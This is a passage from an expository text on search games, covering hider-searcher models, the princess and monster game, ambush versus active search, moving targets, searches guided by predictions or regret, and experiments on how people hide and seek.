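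The same method works for any number of locations, as long as the hider can get from each location to every other, even if it takes several steps. After a failed look at location i, a hider at location j moves one step towards i with probability q_j H, where H is the total prior probability of j and all locations whose route to i passes through j. Since q_j and H are at most 1, q_j H is always a valid probability, and moving this way restores the equalizing prior exactly.

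A hider who sees nothing and can only move to an adjacent location can't guarantee three looks. Suppose he moves so that he is always equally likely to be at each of the three locations. Because he can't go from location 3 to location 1 in one step, a searcher who fails to find him at 3 and then looks at 1 finds him with probability 1/2 instead of 1/3. To guarantee three looks without spies, he would need each location to be independent of all the earlier ones, which is impossible if he can only move next door. He can guarantee three looks if he has either spies or the freedom to jump to any location.

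Eagle and Washburn (1991), in *Cumulative search‐evasion games*, study games in which each player follows a plan chosen in advance and learns nothing until a fixed period ends. A player's position at one time limits where that player can be next. The payoff depends on both positions at each time and adds up over the period, so it could, for example, count how often the searcher and the hider are in the same place.

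Because the payoff is a sum, each player cares only about how likely the other is to be at each place at each time. In the row of three locations, a hider who picks one at random and never leaves it meets the searcher in a third of the periods on average, whatever she does. He has no need to move, because she never learns that a look has failed and so can't rule out that location.

### Seeing the start of the route

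In Surve and colleagues' game, the hider sees only the first few stops on the searcher's route before he decides whether to pay to move his treasure.

In the worked example, location 1 is one unit straight ahead of the searcher's starting point. Locations 2 and 3 are one unit further on and one unit to either side. The hider sees where the searcher stops first, and he loses one unit of distance if he moves the treasure.

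If he couldn't move the treasure, she could play optimally by choosing with equal probability among four routes: 1, 2, 3; 1, 3, 2; 2, 3, 1; and 3, 2, 1. She would travel 3.325 units on average, wherever he hid it. Suppose she uses this strategy without knowing that he can move the treasure. When she goes to location 1 first, he learns nothing useful, because either of the others may be next. When she goes to location 2 first, he knows that she will go to 3 next and then 1. If the treasure is at 3, she would reach it after 4.24 units. He can move it to location 1, where she arrives after 5.65, and he is 0.41 better off even after the penalty for moving. By hiding the treasure at location 3 and moving it only when she starts at location 2, he raises his average to 3.429.

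A searcher who expects this should sometimes visit location 1 second. When she starts at 2 or 3, she goes to 1 next about 15 per cent of the time, which is just enough to remove his net gain from moving. She also starts at location 1 slightly less often, about 46 per cent of the time. These changes hold him to 3.351, so anticipating the move avoids three quarters of the loss it would have caused her.

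Surve and colleagues give figures of 3.646 for a game with switching and 2.914 for a searcher who anticipates it. The higher figure is too favourable to the hider, because the calculation lets him choose his move as if he could see the searcher's whole route. The lower one favours the searcher too much, because the calculation solves the rest of the game separately for each hiding place and so lets her plan the rest of her route as if she knew where the treasure was. That is why she seems to do better than 3.325, her result when the treasure can't move, even though giving the hider an extra option can't help her.

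Their main theorem applies when the searcher doesn't expect the hider to move. Let c* be the greatest distance she could still travel, on any route she might use, between a location she hasn't visited when the hider gets his glimpse and the end of that route. If moving costs c, the expected value of the information is at most c* − c, and zero once c reaches c*. In the example c* is 2, but against the four equally likely routes the hider stops gaining at a cost of about 1.41, so the bound holds but isn't exact.

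Surve and colleagues also define the value of information cautiously. The hider knows which routes the searcher might take but not how likely each one is, and he assumes the worst. At a cost of 1, they therefore calculate that the glimpse has an expected value of zero, although a hider who knows that the four routes are equally likely gains 0.10 from it on average.

The glimpse can help the hider only if the searcher randomises. If she has a single best route and he has a single best reply to it, he already knows where she will go and learns nothing from seeing her set off. Surve and colleagues mention that this could happen when the starting point and the locations all lie on one line.

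They also argue that a later glimpse can never be worth more than an earlier one, because the hider has fewer places left to move to. This doesn't establish a general rule, because the hider also knows more about the rest of the route by then. Suppose the searcher will take either 1, 2, 3, 4 or 1, 4, 3, 2. Only her second stop shows the hider which location she will reach last, so a hider at location 3 might well prefer to wait for the second glimpse. Their numerical results do fit the claim.

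### The princess and the monster

In Isaacs's princess and monster game, both players are in a completely dark room and know where the walls are. The monster moves at a fixed speed and catches the princess when it comes within a short distance of her, called the capture radius. She can move however she likes, and the payoff is the time until the monster catches her.

Gal solved this game in the late 1970s. The princess goes to a random point in the room, stays there for neither too short nor too long a time, then independently picks another random point, and so on. The monster divides the room into many narrow rectangles, picks one at random, searches it in a particular way, and then picks again.

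These strategies resemble those in Norris's game with free moves. The princess picks new random locations without knowing where the monster has been, as a hider without spies does, and the monster uses a kind of memoryless search. Unlike Norris's hider, the princess also waits between moves. He moves between looks, when nobody can catch him, but she has to cross the room while the monster is hunting. If she waits too briefly, she spends most of her time moving and is more likely to run into it, but if she waits too long, it can rule out one part of the room after another.

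Moving about doubles the average time it takes to catch the princess, much as free movement almost doubles the length of a discrete search with many identical locations and perfect looks. A monster with capture radius R and speed v sweeps an area of 2Rv per unit of time. If the princess is always equally likely to be anywhere in a room of area A, the monster takes A/(2Rv) on average to catch her. If she stood still, it could sweep the whole room in about that time without covering the same ground twice, and would find her in half that time on average.

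*Results of Playing an Evasion Game* (Washburn, 1978) reports 245 plays of a similar game by officer students at the Naval Postgraduate School, who used screens and joysticks. The searcher could cross the square playing area in 15.42 seconds and had a capture radius of 2.86 per cent of its side. The hider moved at a fifth of the searcher's speed. The formula above gives 270 seconds for a random search and 135 for a perfect sweep against a hider who stands still.

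| What the hider could see | Average time to capture |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 265 seconds |
| The searcher's direction | 367 seconds |
| Her direction and distance | 407 seconds |

When the hider saw nothing, most searchers tried to sweep the square systematically, but they took almost exactly as long as a random search would. Washburn thought this was mainly because the hider's slow, aimless drifting was enough to spoil the sweep, and to a lesser extent because the players had difficulty avoiding ground they had already covered.

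Hiders who could see the searcher stayed free about 50% longer, and seeing only her direction gave them most of that gain. Spies don't help the hider in Norris's game with free moves because the searcher there can look anywhere next, whereas a searcher who has to travel across the screen can only reach places near her last position.

The hiders used two main tactics. Some tried to slip in behind the searcher, reasoning that she probably wouldn't go back to where she had just been. Norris's hider does the same when he moves to the place she has just searched. Others got as far from her as possible, as targets tend to do in *Dynamic search games*. Washburn suspected that the optimal strategy might be a mixture. Sharp turns catch a hider who follows close behind, but they slow the searcher down and so help one who runs. Small differences in his averages may not mean much, because the students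 improved with practice and shared tactics, and different classes played different versions.

When the players can move only along the edges of a network, the game is surprisingly hard to solve. *The "Princess and Monster" game on an interval* notes that the circle was the only network anyone had solved. The interval had apparently been overlooked because it seemed trivial. Suppose the interval is two units long and both players move at speed 1. The obvious search starts at a random end and sweeps to the other. The hider can wait in the middle until the searcher has almost reached him, then run to a random end. Half the time he runs into her after one unit of time, and half the time he reaches the far end and lasts two, so he averages 1.5. More elaborate search strategies reduce the expected time by about 8.6 per cent, but nobody has proved what the game's value is.

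### Lying in wait

The game on a star, in which many arms meet at a centre, is also unsolved. To change arms, a hider has to pass through the centre, where the searcher may be waiting. Alpern, Fokkink and colleagues give this as the motivation for a simpler game in *On search games that include ambush*, where the region has an area but no shape. At any moment the searcher can either cruise, which covers new ground, or lie in ambush, which catches the hider if he moves.

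*A Search Game Model of Ambush vs Active Search Predation* (Alpern, Casas and colleagues, 2010) solves a version in which the region has area 1 and the searcher needs one unit of time to cruise through all of it. If the hider moves while she is cruising, he reaches a new random place and she has to start over.

Suppose the searcher always cruises. A hider who stays put then lasts half a unit of time on average, while one who keeps moving lasts a whole unit, because he makes her earlier searching worthless and runs no risk. She can deter him from moving by stopping to ambush him, but she isn't searching while she waits.

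To find the right balance, let s be the fraction of the region she has searched since his last move, and let p be the probability that she is cruising at that point. Let W be his expected remaining time before she finds him, and let V be the value of W when s = 0.

If the hider moves now, he escapes with probability p and is back at the start, so moving is worth pV. He is indifferent about when to move only if W equals pV throughout.

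If he stays for a short time dt instead, she covers an area p·dt of the remaining 1 − s, and finds him with probability p·dt/(1 − s). His expected time therefore satisfies

1 − pW/(1 − s) + pW′ = 0,

where W′ is the rate at which W changes as s grows. Substituting W = pV gives

V · (p²/(1 − s) − pp′) = 1.

This has a solution of the form p² = k(1 − s), with V = 2/(3k). (The equation has other solutions, but in those p leaves the range from 0 to 1 before the search is complete.) The searcher wants V to be small, so she wants k to be large. At the start p is √k, which can't be more than 1, so the best she can do is k = 1. The result is the square-root law:

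p = √(1 − s).

The searcher should cruise with probability equal to the square root of the fraction of the region she has not yet searched. The value of the game is 2/3.

| Time since he last moved | Fraction searched | Chance that she is cruising |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.438 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 1.5 | 0.938 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 |

The searcher begins by cruising all the time, because she has not yet searched anything and so loses nothing if the hider moves. Later she has more to lose and he has more reason to move, so she lies in wait more often. Under this law, she finds him after 2/3 of a unit on average, whether he moves at once, later or never.

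If the searcher cruises with the same probability throughout, her best probability is about 0.87, which can hold the hider to 0.77. If she follows the square-root law, she removes two thirds of what the hider would gain from moving if she only cruised.

The hider still moves despite the threat of ambush, because if he never moved, the searcher would have no reason to wait for him and could find him in half a unit of time by cruising throughout. In his optimal strategy he moves at random, at a rate of 3/(2√(1 − s)) per unit of time. The rate is 1.5 at the start and 3 when she has searched three quarters of the region (s = 3/4). If both play optimally, he gets away safely once on average before she catches him. She makes four in five captures by cruising and the rest by ambush.

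Alpern and colleagues meant their game to model predators. Biologists usually explained a predator's switch from one way of hunting to the other by a change in the weather, the number of prey, its own hunger or some other condition. In this game the searcher switches even though the only thing that has changed is how much ground she has covered. The hider's risk in moving also depends on her decisions, whereas in models of fugitives that risk is usually a fixed number. Fokkink has since added a time limit, after which the predator gives up and the prey escapes.

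### A target with no plan

A drifting boat or a lost hiker may move between looks too, but neither is trying to avoid the searcher. If she knows the probabilities of it moving from each location to every other, she can update her prior by Bayes' rule after each failed look, then apply those probabilities to get the prior for the next look. As with any prior she knows, she has no reason to randomise.

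Take two locations and looks that never miss. The target starts in either with probability 1/2 and changes places between looks with a known probability x. After a failed look at one location she knows that it was at the other, so she looks there next if x is below 1/2, and looks in the same place again if x is above 1/2. She needs

1 + 1/(2m)

looks on average, where m is the larger of x and 1 − x. If the target never moves, this is 1.5 looks. If x = 0.3, it is 1.71, and if x = 0.9 it is only 1.56, because a target that nearly always moves is almost as predictable as one that never does. The maximum is two looks, at x = 1/2, and two is also the value against a hider who can move freely. A target with no plan is as hard to find as an intelligent hider only if its rules happen to be the ones he would have chosen.

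The searcher's optimisation problem is harder with more locations, even though she has no opponent. Duvocelle and colleagues credit S. S. Brown with a 1980 method for generating optimal search plans step by step for a target that moves by a Markov process.

In one game, two rival searchers take turns looking for a moving target. Each sees where the other looks, knows how the target moves, and wants to find it first. A look can therefore be good because it is likely to succeed, or because the rival learns little if it fails.

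A small example shows how much these can differ. Suppose a target at location 2 stays there for good, while a target at location 1 moves to location 2 or stays with equal probability after every failed look. The target starts at location 1 with probability 0.55. A lone searcher should look there first. If she fails, she knows the target is at location 2, so she needs 1.45 looks on average.

With a rival, she should look at location 2 first, although the target is less likely to be there. If she looked at location 1 and failed, her rival would know exactly where to go, and she would win with probability 0.55. If she looks at location 2 and fails, the target was at location 1 and is now equally likely to be in either place. Her rival should also look at location 2, for the same reason, and wins from that position with probability 2/3. Her own chance of winning is

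0.45 + 0.55 × 1/3 = 0.633.

Duvocelle and colleagues prove that their game always has a value, and that each searcher has a non-random strategy that gets as close to it as she likes. In some games, no strategy, random or not, reaches the value exactly. An optimal strategy does exist if the rules of movement never change, the target can get from every location to every other, and it doesn't move in a fixed cycle.

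## Is the worst-case prior the right thing to plan for?

A searcher who plans for the worst case when looking for a drifting boat wastes time that a forecast of the currents could have saved, because the boat doesn't choose its position to avoid her. But if she relies on a forecast to find a smuggler who has also read it, he will hide wherever it leads her to look last.

### What the guarantee covers

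With two locations and detection probabilities of 1/2, a searcher who tosses a coin to decide where to start, and then alternates, needs 3.5 looks on average wherever the hider is. She doesn't need to know his habits, and only the result of the toss has to stay secret. This is useful to an arms inspectorate, which struggles to keep its procedures secret for long.

The guarantee covers errors about where the hider is, but it still depends on the other numbers in the model. If the searcher has overestimated the detection probability at location 1 and it is really 1/4, the same search takes 7.5 looks on average to find a hider there.

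### The price of pessimism

Norris wrote in his conclusion that if the target is not a conscious opponent, the searcher has no reason to suppose that the worst prior applies, and any reasonable statistical estimate should serve her better than his solution, which he called "the pessimist's approach".

Suppose the currents put the boat at location 1 with probability 0.9, and both detection probabilities are 1/2. A searcher who trusts this number looks at location 1 four times before she first tries location 2, and then alternates. On average, she needs 2.125 looks if the boat is at location 1 and 7 looks if it is at location 2, or 2.61 overall. The coin toss takes 3.5 looks on average, 34 per cent more.

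Her estimate doesn't have to be exact, because the plan made for 0.9 beats the coin toss as long as the true probability is above about 0.72. Below that, she would have done better planning for the worst case. If the boat is equally likely to be in either place, her plan takes 4.56 looks. Norris's advice therefore depends heavily on what counts as "reasonable".

*The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability of a uniformly optimal search plan* (2026) is about this kind of gap between belief and fact. A uniformly optimal plan, the standard one in Bayesian search, maximises the probability of detection at every moment, as calculated from the searcher's own prior. In the boat example, the searcher believes that her first four looks will succeed with probability 0.84, but if the boat is at location 2, the true probability is zero. The paper proves that the true probability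 still approaches one if the search goes on long enough.

*On the true detection probability of the uniformly optimal search plan* (2023) left open the problem of finding a plan that maximises the true probability at every moment. The 2026 paper shows that the problem can't be solved. With two locations, for example, the best place to look first is wherever the boat is, which the searcher doesn't know.

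### Trusting a lead part of the way

A searcher may have a prediction, such as a witness's report, without knowing how likely it is to be right. In *Search Games with Predictions*, Angelopoulos, Lidbetter and Panagiotou (2024) judge each strategy by two numbers. Its consistency is the longest average search if the prediction is correct, and its robustness is the longest average search with no assumption about the prediction. They find all the strategies for which neither number can be improved without worsening the other.

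If the witness names location 1 in the same two-location game, these are some of them. All but the first are plans from the lower envelope.

| Looks at 1 before the first look at 2 | Average if the witness is right | Average if the witness is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None or one, by coin toss | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 5 |
| 3 | 2.25 | 6 |
| 4 | 2.125 | 7 |

From the second row on, each extra look at the start adds one look to her search if the witness is wrong, and saves her half as much as the previous extra look if the witness is right. Unless she is very sure of the lead, she should stop after two or three.

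If looks never miss, the searcher can use a simpler compromise, following the witness completely with some probability and otherwise ignoring the report. If looks can miss, following the witness completely means searching location 1 forever, and even a small chance of doing that makes her average search infinitely long when the witness is wrong.

With many locations and perfect looks, following a lead can save the searcher several looks if it is true and add few if it is false. Suppose there are ten identical locations and the witness says that the hider is in one of two. Without the report, the searcher needs 5.5 looks on average. If she searches the two named locations first, she needs an average of 1.5 looks if the report is true and 6.5 if it is false. She gains from following it whenever it is right more than 20 per cent of the time, which is how often a random guess of two locations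 would be right. Even if the hider planted the report to mislead her, following it adds only one look on average.

### Regret

A searcher can also change what she counts as a bad result. Lidbetter and Lin (2018), in *Searching for Multiple Objects in Multiple Locations*, give the example of two boxes that cost $10 and $1 to open, with five objects hidden in them. As in Kleiner's game, she finds at most one object each time she opens a box. A hider who wants to maximize her cost can put all five in the expensive box, so that she pays at least $50. But if she opens only that box, five times, and finds them all, her regret is zero. Regret is the amount she paid minus the amount she would have paid if she had known where everything was. Lidbetter and Lin suggest it as the better measure when no opponent chose the hiding places, as in a search for earthquake survivors.

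The two measures can lead to very different searches. Keep the same boxes but hide only one object:

| What she minimises | Chance that she opens the $10 box first | Average cost if the object is there | Average cost if it is in the $1 box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case cost | 10/11 | $10.09 | $10.09 |
| Worst-case regret | 1/11 | $10.91 | $1.91 |

To minimise the worst-case cost, she usually opens the expensive box first. That saves her 82 cents if the object is there and wastes $8.18 if it isn't. This strategy makes sense only against someone who wants her to spend money. The worst-case prior is the same in both games, with the object in the expensive box ten times out of eleven. Against that prior she does equally well with either order, so she can't use the prior alone to decide which box to open first.

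Regret is still a pessimistic measure, because the hider in this game chooses the prior that maximizes the searcher's regret. Survivors of an earthquake aren't distributed that way either. If the searcher has a good estimate of where they are, Norris's advice applies here as well.

For several objects, Lidbetter and Lin solve the regret game completely, but they solve the cost game only for two boxes or for equal costs. The cost game is harder partly because the hider may do better by always putting an object in the expensive box, as in Kleiner's game. With two objects and the same $10 and $1 boxes, this guarantees him $20.09, compared with $20.02 from the equalizing strategy. If each box can hold only one object, though, the regret game is harder. It has a solution only when there is one object fewer than there are boxes, whereas Lidbetter had already solved the cost game in 2013.

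### A search that may be cut short

Bad weather or a lack of money may stop the search before it succeeds. If the searcher doesn't know how many looks she will have, it seems that she would have to guess, and that a strategy suited to one deadline would do badly at another.

Lin and Singham (2016), in *Finding a hider by an unknown deadline*, prove that a single randomised strategy gives the searcher the best guaranteed chance of success for every deadline, even if the hider knows the deadline and she doesn't.

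In the earlier example, with detection probabilities of 1/2 and 1, the searcher looks at location 1 first with probability 2/3. If that look fails, she looks there again with probability 3/5 and otherwise tries location 2. If she started at location 2 and found nobody, she goes to location 1 and stays there. She chooses the probabilities for later looks in the same way, so that after each look she is equally likely to have found the hider whichever location he is in.

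| Strategy | Guaranteed chance within one look | Within two | Within three | Average looks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for every deadline | 0.333 | 0.6 | 0.778 | 2.53 |
| Shortest average search | 0 | 0.6 | 0.75 | 2.4 |

The strategy with the shortest average search time always starts at location 1, so a hider at location 2 is safe if the search ends after one look. The deadline strategy avoids this, but its average search time is about 5 per cent longer. Lin and Singham (2015) also compared the two strategies and judged the deadline strategy more robust when every look takes the same time.

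When the length of the search is unknown, the searcher has a single best strategy, but there is no single worst-case prior. The hider's best probability of being at location 1 is 2/3 against one look, 4/5 against two and 8/9 against three.

### A target who may want to be found

A missing teenager may be lost or may have run away. Alpern and Gal introduced this problem in *Searching for an agent who may or may not want to be found* (2002). With known probability c, the target wants the searcher to find him, and otherwise he tries to evade her. If c = 0, this is an ordinary search game, and if c = 1, it is a rendezvous problem, in which both want to meet as soon as possible.

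Gal and Howard (2003), in *Rendezvous-evasion search in two boxes with incomplete information*, study a small version with two boxes, A and B. The target starts in B, and if he wants to be found, he stays there as instructed. If not, he may change boxes before each look. Assume that looks never miss. The solution is then short enough to work out by hand:

| Probability that he wants to be found | Chance that she looks in B first | Average looks |
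|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 1.4 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

When c is above 2/3, she should always look in B first, although an evader can then be sure of surviving the first look. If B is empty, she knows the target is an evader and tosses a coin before every later look. When c is 0.5, she sometimes starts with A. If she finds nobody there, the target is more likely to be a cooperator, so she looks in B next.

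Here she assumes the worst about what an evader will do but not about whether the target is one, so c is another estimate that can be wrong. If she estimates c at 0.8 and the target is an evader, she needs three looks on average instead of two. If she treats every target as an evader, she needs two looks on average to find a lost child instead of one.

### When the players' interests are not exactly opposed

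In a zero-sum game, a minimax strategy is also part of a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither player can gain by changing only their own. This is no longer guaranteed when the hider cares about something that doesn't matter to the searcher.

Suppose there are two locations and the searcher can look in one, where she is certain to find the hider if he is there. Escaping is worth 1 to him, and being at location 1 is worth an extra 0.2 whether or not she finds him. In equilibrium he still hides in each place half the time, because if he favored one, she would look there. She looks at location 1 with probability 0.6, which offsets his preference for it, and she finds him half the time.

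The searcher could have guaranteed the same one-half chance of finding the hider by tossing a coin. If she uses the equilibrium strategy and has misjudged his preferences, he may go to location 2, where she finds him only 40 per cent of the time. So in this game the equilibrium strategy is riskier than the minimax one and, on average, no better.

Knowing what he likes does help her if she can commit publicly. If she announces that she will search location 1 with a probability just under 0.6, he prefers to go there, and she finds him almost 60 per cent of the time. This works only if he believes her and she is right about the 0.2.

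### How people hide and seek

In the 1990s, Ariel Rubinstein, Amos Tversky and Dana Heller tested whether people randomise as they should in theory. They showed subjects four boxes in a row, labelled A, B, A and A. One player hid a prize in one of the boxes, and another player could open one box. The labels don't affect the payoffs, so both players should choose each box with probability 1/4, and the seeker should win 25 per cent of the time.

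In *Fatal Attraction*, Crawford and Iriberri (2007) reanalysed this experiment together with five similar ones. Some of those used different labels or put the B in a different position, and in two the hidden object was a mine that the seeker wanted to avoid. Crawford and Iriberri matched up the corresponding boxes across experiments and swapped the hider and seeker roles in the mine games, because a player who hides a mine wants the other to find it.

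| | A | B | A | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiders, first experiment (53 people) | 9% | 36% | 40% | 15% |
| Seekers, first experiment (62 people) | 13% | 31% | 45% | 11% |
| Hiders, all six (624 people) | 22% | 21% | 37% | 21% |
| Seekers, all six (560 people) | 18% | 21% | 46% | 15% |

The third box, which is neither at an end nor oddly labelled, was the most popular choice among both hiders and seekers. In the first experiment, a randomly chosen seeker would beat a randomly chosen hider 32 per cent of the time. The hiders could have kept this to 25 per cent by drawing lots to choose a box.

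Rubinstein and his colleagues concluded that the players hardly thought strategically. Hiders avoided the ends without considering that seekers would avoid them too. Rubinstein (2002) also recalls that people in pilot sessions, who played a series of such games with different labels, followed rules such as staying away from the edges.

Crawford and Iriberri disagree, because simple carelessness doesn't explain why seekers chose the third box even more often than hiders did. In their model, everyone starts by imagining a naive player drawn to the boxes that stand out, which are the B and the two ends. A level-1 player responds to that naive player, a level-2 player responds to level 1, and so on. A level-1 hider picks the third box to avoid the naive seeker, and a level-2 seeker looks there to catch the level-1 hider. Level-3 hiders expect this and avoid the third box, so level-4 seekers don't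 look there.

A mixture of 19 per cent level 1, 32 per cent level 2, 24 per cent level 3 and 25 per cent level 4 comes close to the observed choices of both sides. The model has several adjustable numbers, so a good fit is not very surprising. A rival model in which people like or dislike certain boxes fits slightly better. Crawford and Iriberri prefer their model partly because it predicted each experiment from the others better than the rival did. Heap, Rojo-Arjona and Sugden later objected that the model does not carry over well to other games, and Crawford (2018) replied in a paper on games with such labels.

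These experiments recorded people's first attempts. In *Hide and Seek in Arizona*, laboratory subjects played a simple game of this kind repeatedly and still departed from the equilibrium. Their choices also showed positive serial correlation, meaning they repeated their last choice more often than a random device would.

People may also care about more than the average result. In the four experiments of *Risk-Taking in Hide-and-Seek and Hide-and-Avoid Games*, with 320 participants, seekers opened eight compartments and kept the coins they found, while hiders kept the rest. If the seeker opens compartments at random, she can expect the same number of coins whether they are spread out or in one pile, but a pile makes the result much more variable. When seekers decided how to bundle the coins, they took greater risks than hiders did. A strategy that guarantees a good average may not appeal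 to someone who prefers to gamble or someone who needs to avoid a very poor result.

### Should the searcher exploit these habits?

Lidbetter discusses the British television series *Hunted*, in which investigators pursued "fugitives". They caught two within days, after a former CIA analyst noticed a pattern in the fugitives' behaviour and predicted which bus route they would take. Lidbetter blames their failure to randomise. Another fugitive, whom an investigator described as a free spirit, was still at large after several episodes, which Lidbetter takes as support for the theory. But a few contestants are weak evidence, and a fugitive can be erratic without choosing with the right probabilities. In Lidbetter's own example, a fugitive choosing between Edinburgh and London should favour London because it takes longer to search.

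Hiders have more reason than seekers to accept the advice to randomise. In the four-box experiment, an evenly randomising hider would have lost 25 per cent of the time instead of 32. An evenly randomising seeker would have won 25 per cent of the time, less than the seekers won by following their habits. Randomising protects a seeker from clever hiders, but it also stops her from winning more often against careless ones.

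A seeker who had seen the results could always open the third box and win 40 per cent of the time against those hiders, but she would never win against a hider who expected this. Let π be the probability that her opponent is playing by habit rather than anticipating her. She wins with probability 0.4π, so she does better than 25 per cent only if π is above 5/8. Opening the third box half the time and a random box otherwise reduces the possible gain and loss but doesn't change the break-even point.

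For a single search against a stranger, 5/8 may be a reasonable bet, but it is a worse one if the hider can watch the searcher and move. Suppose there are two locations, a look at the right one always finds the hider, moves are free, and the hider is habitually at location 1 for 60 per cent of looks. If the searcher raises her probability of looking there from 0.5 to 0.6, the average search falls from 2 looks to 1.92. If he notices and stays at location 2, it rises to 2.5. She has to be about 87 per cent sure that he won't notice for this small change to be worthwhile. If she always looks at location 1, she needs only 1.67 looks on average while his habit lasts, but she never finds him if he notices and stays at location 2.
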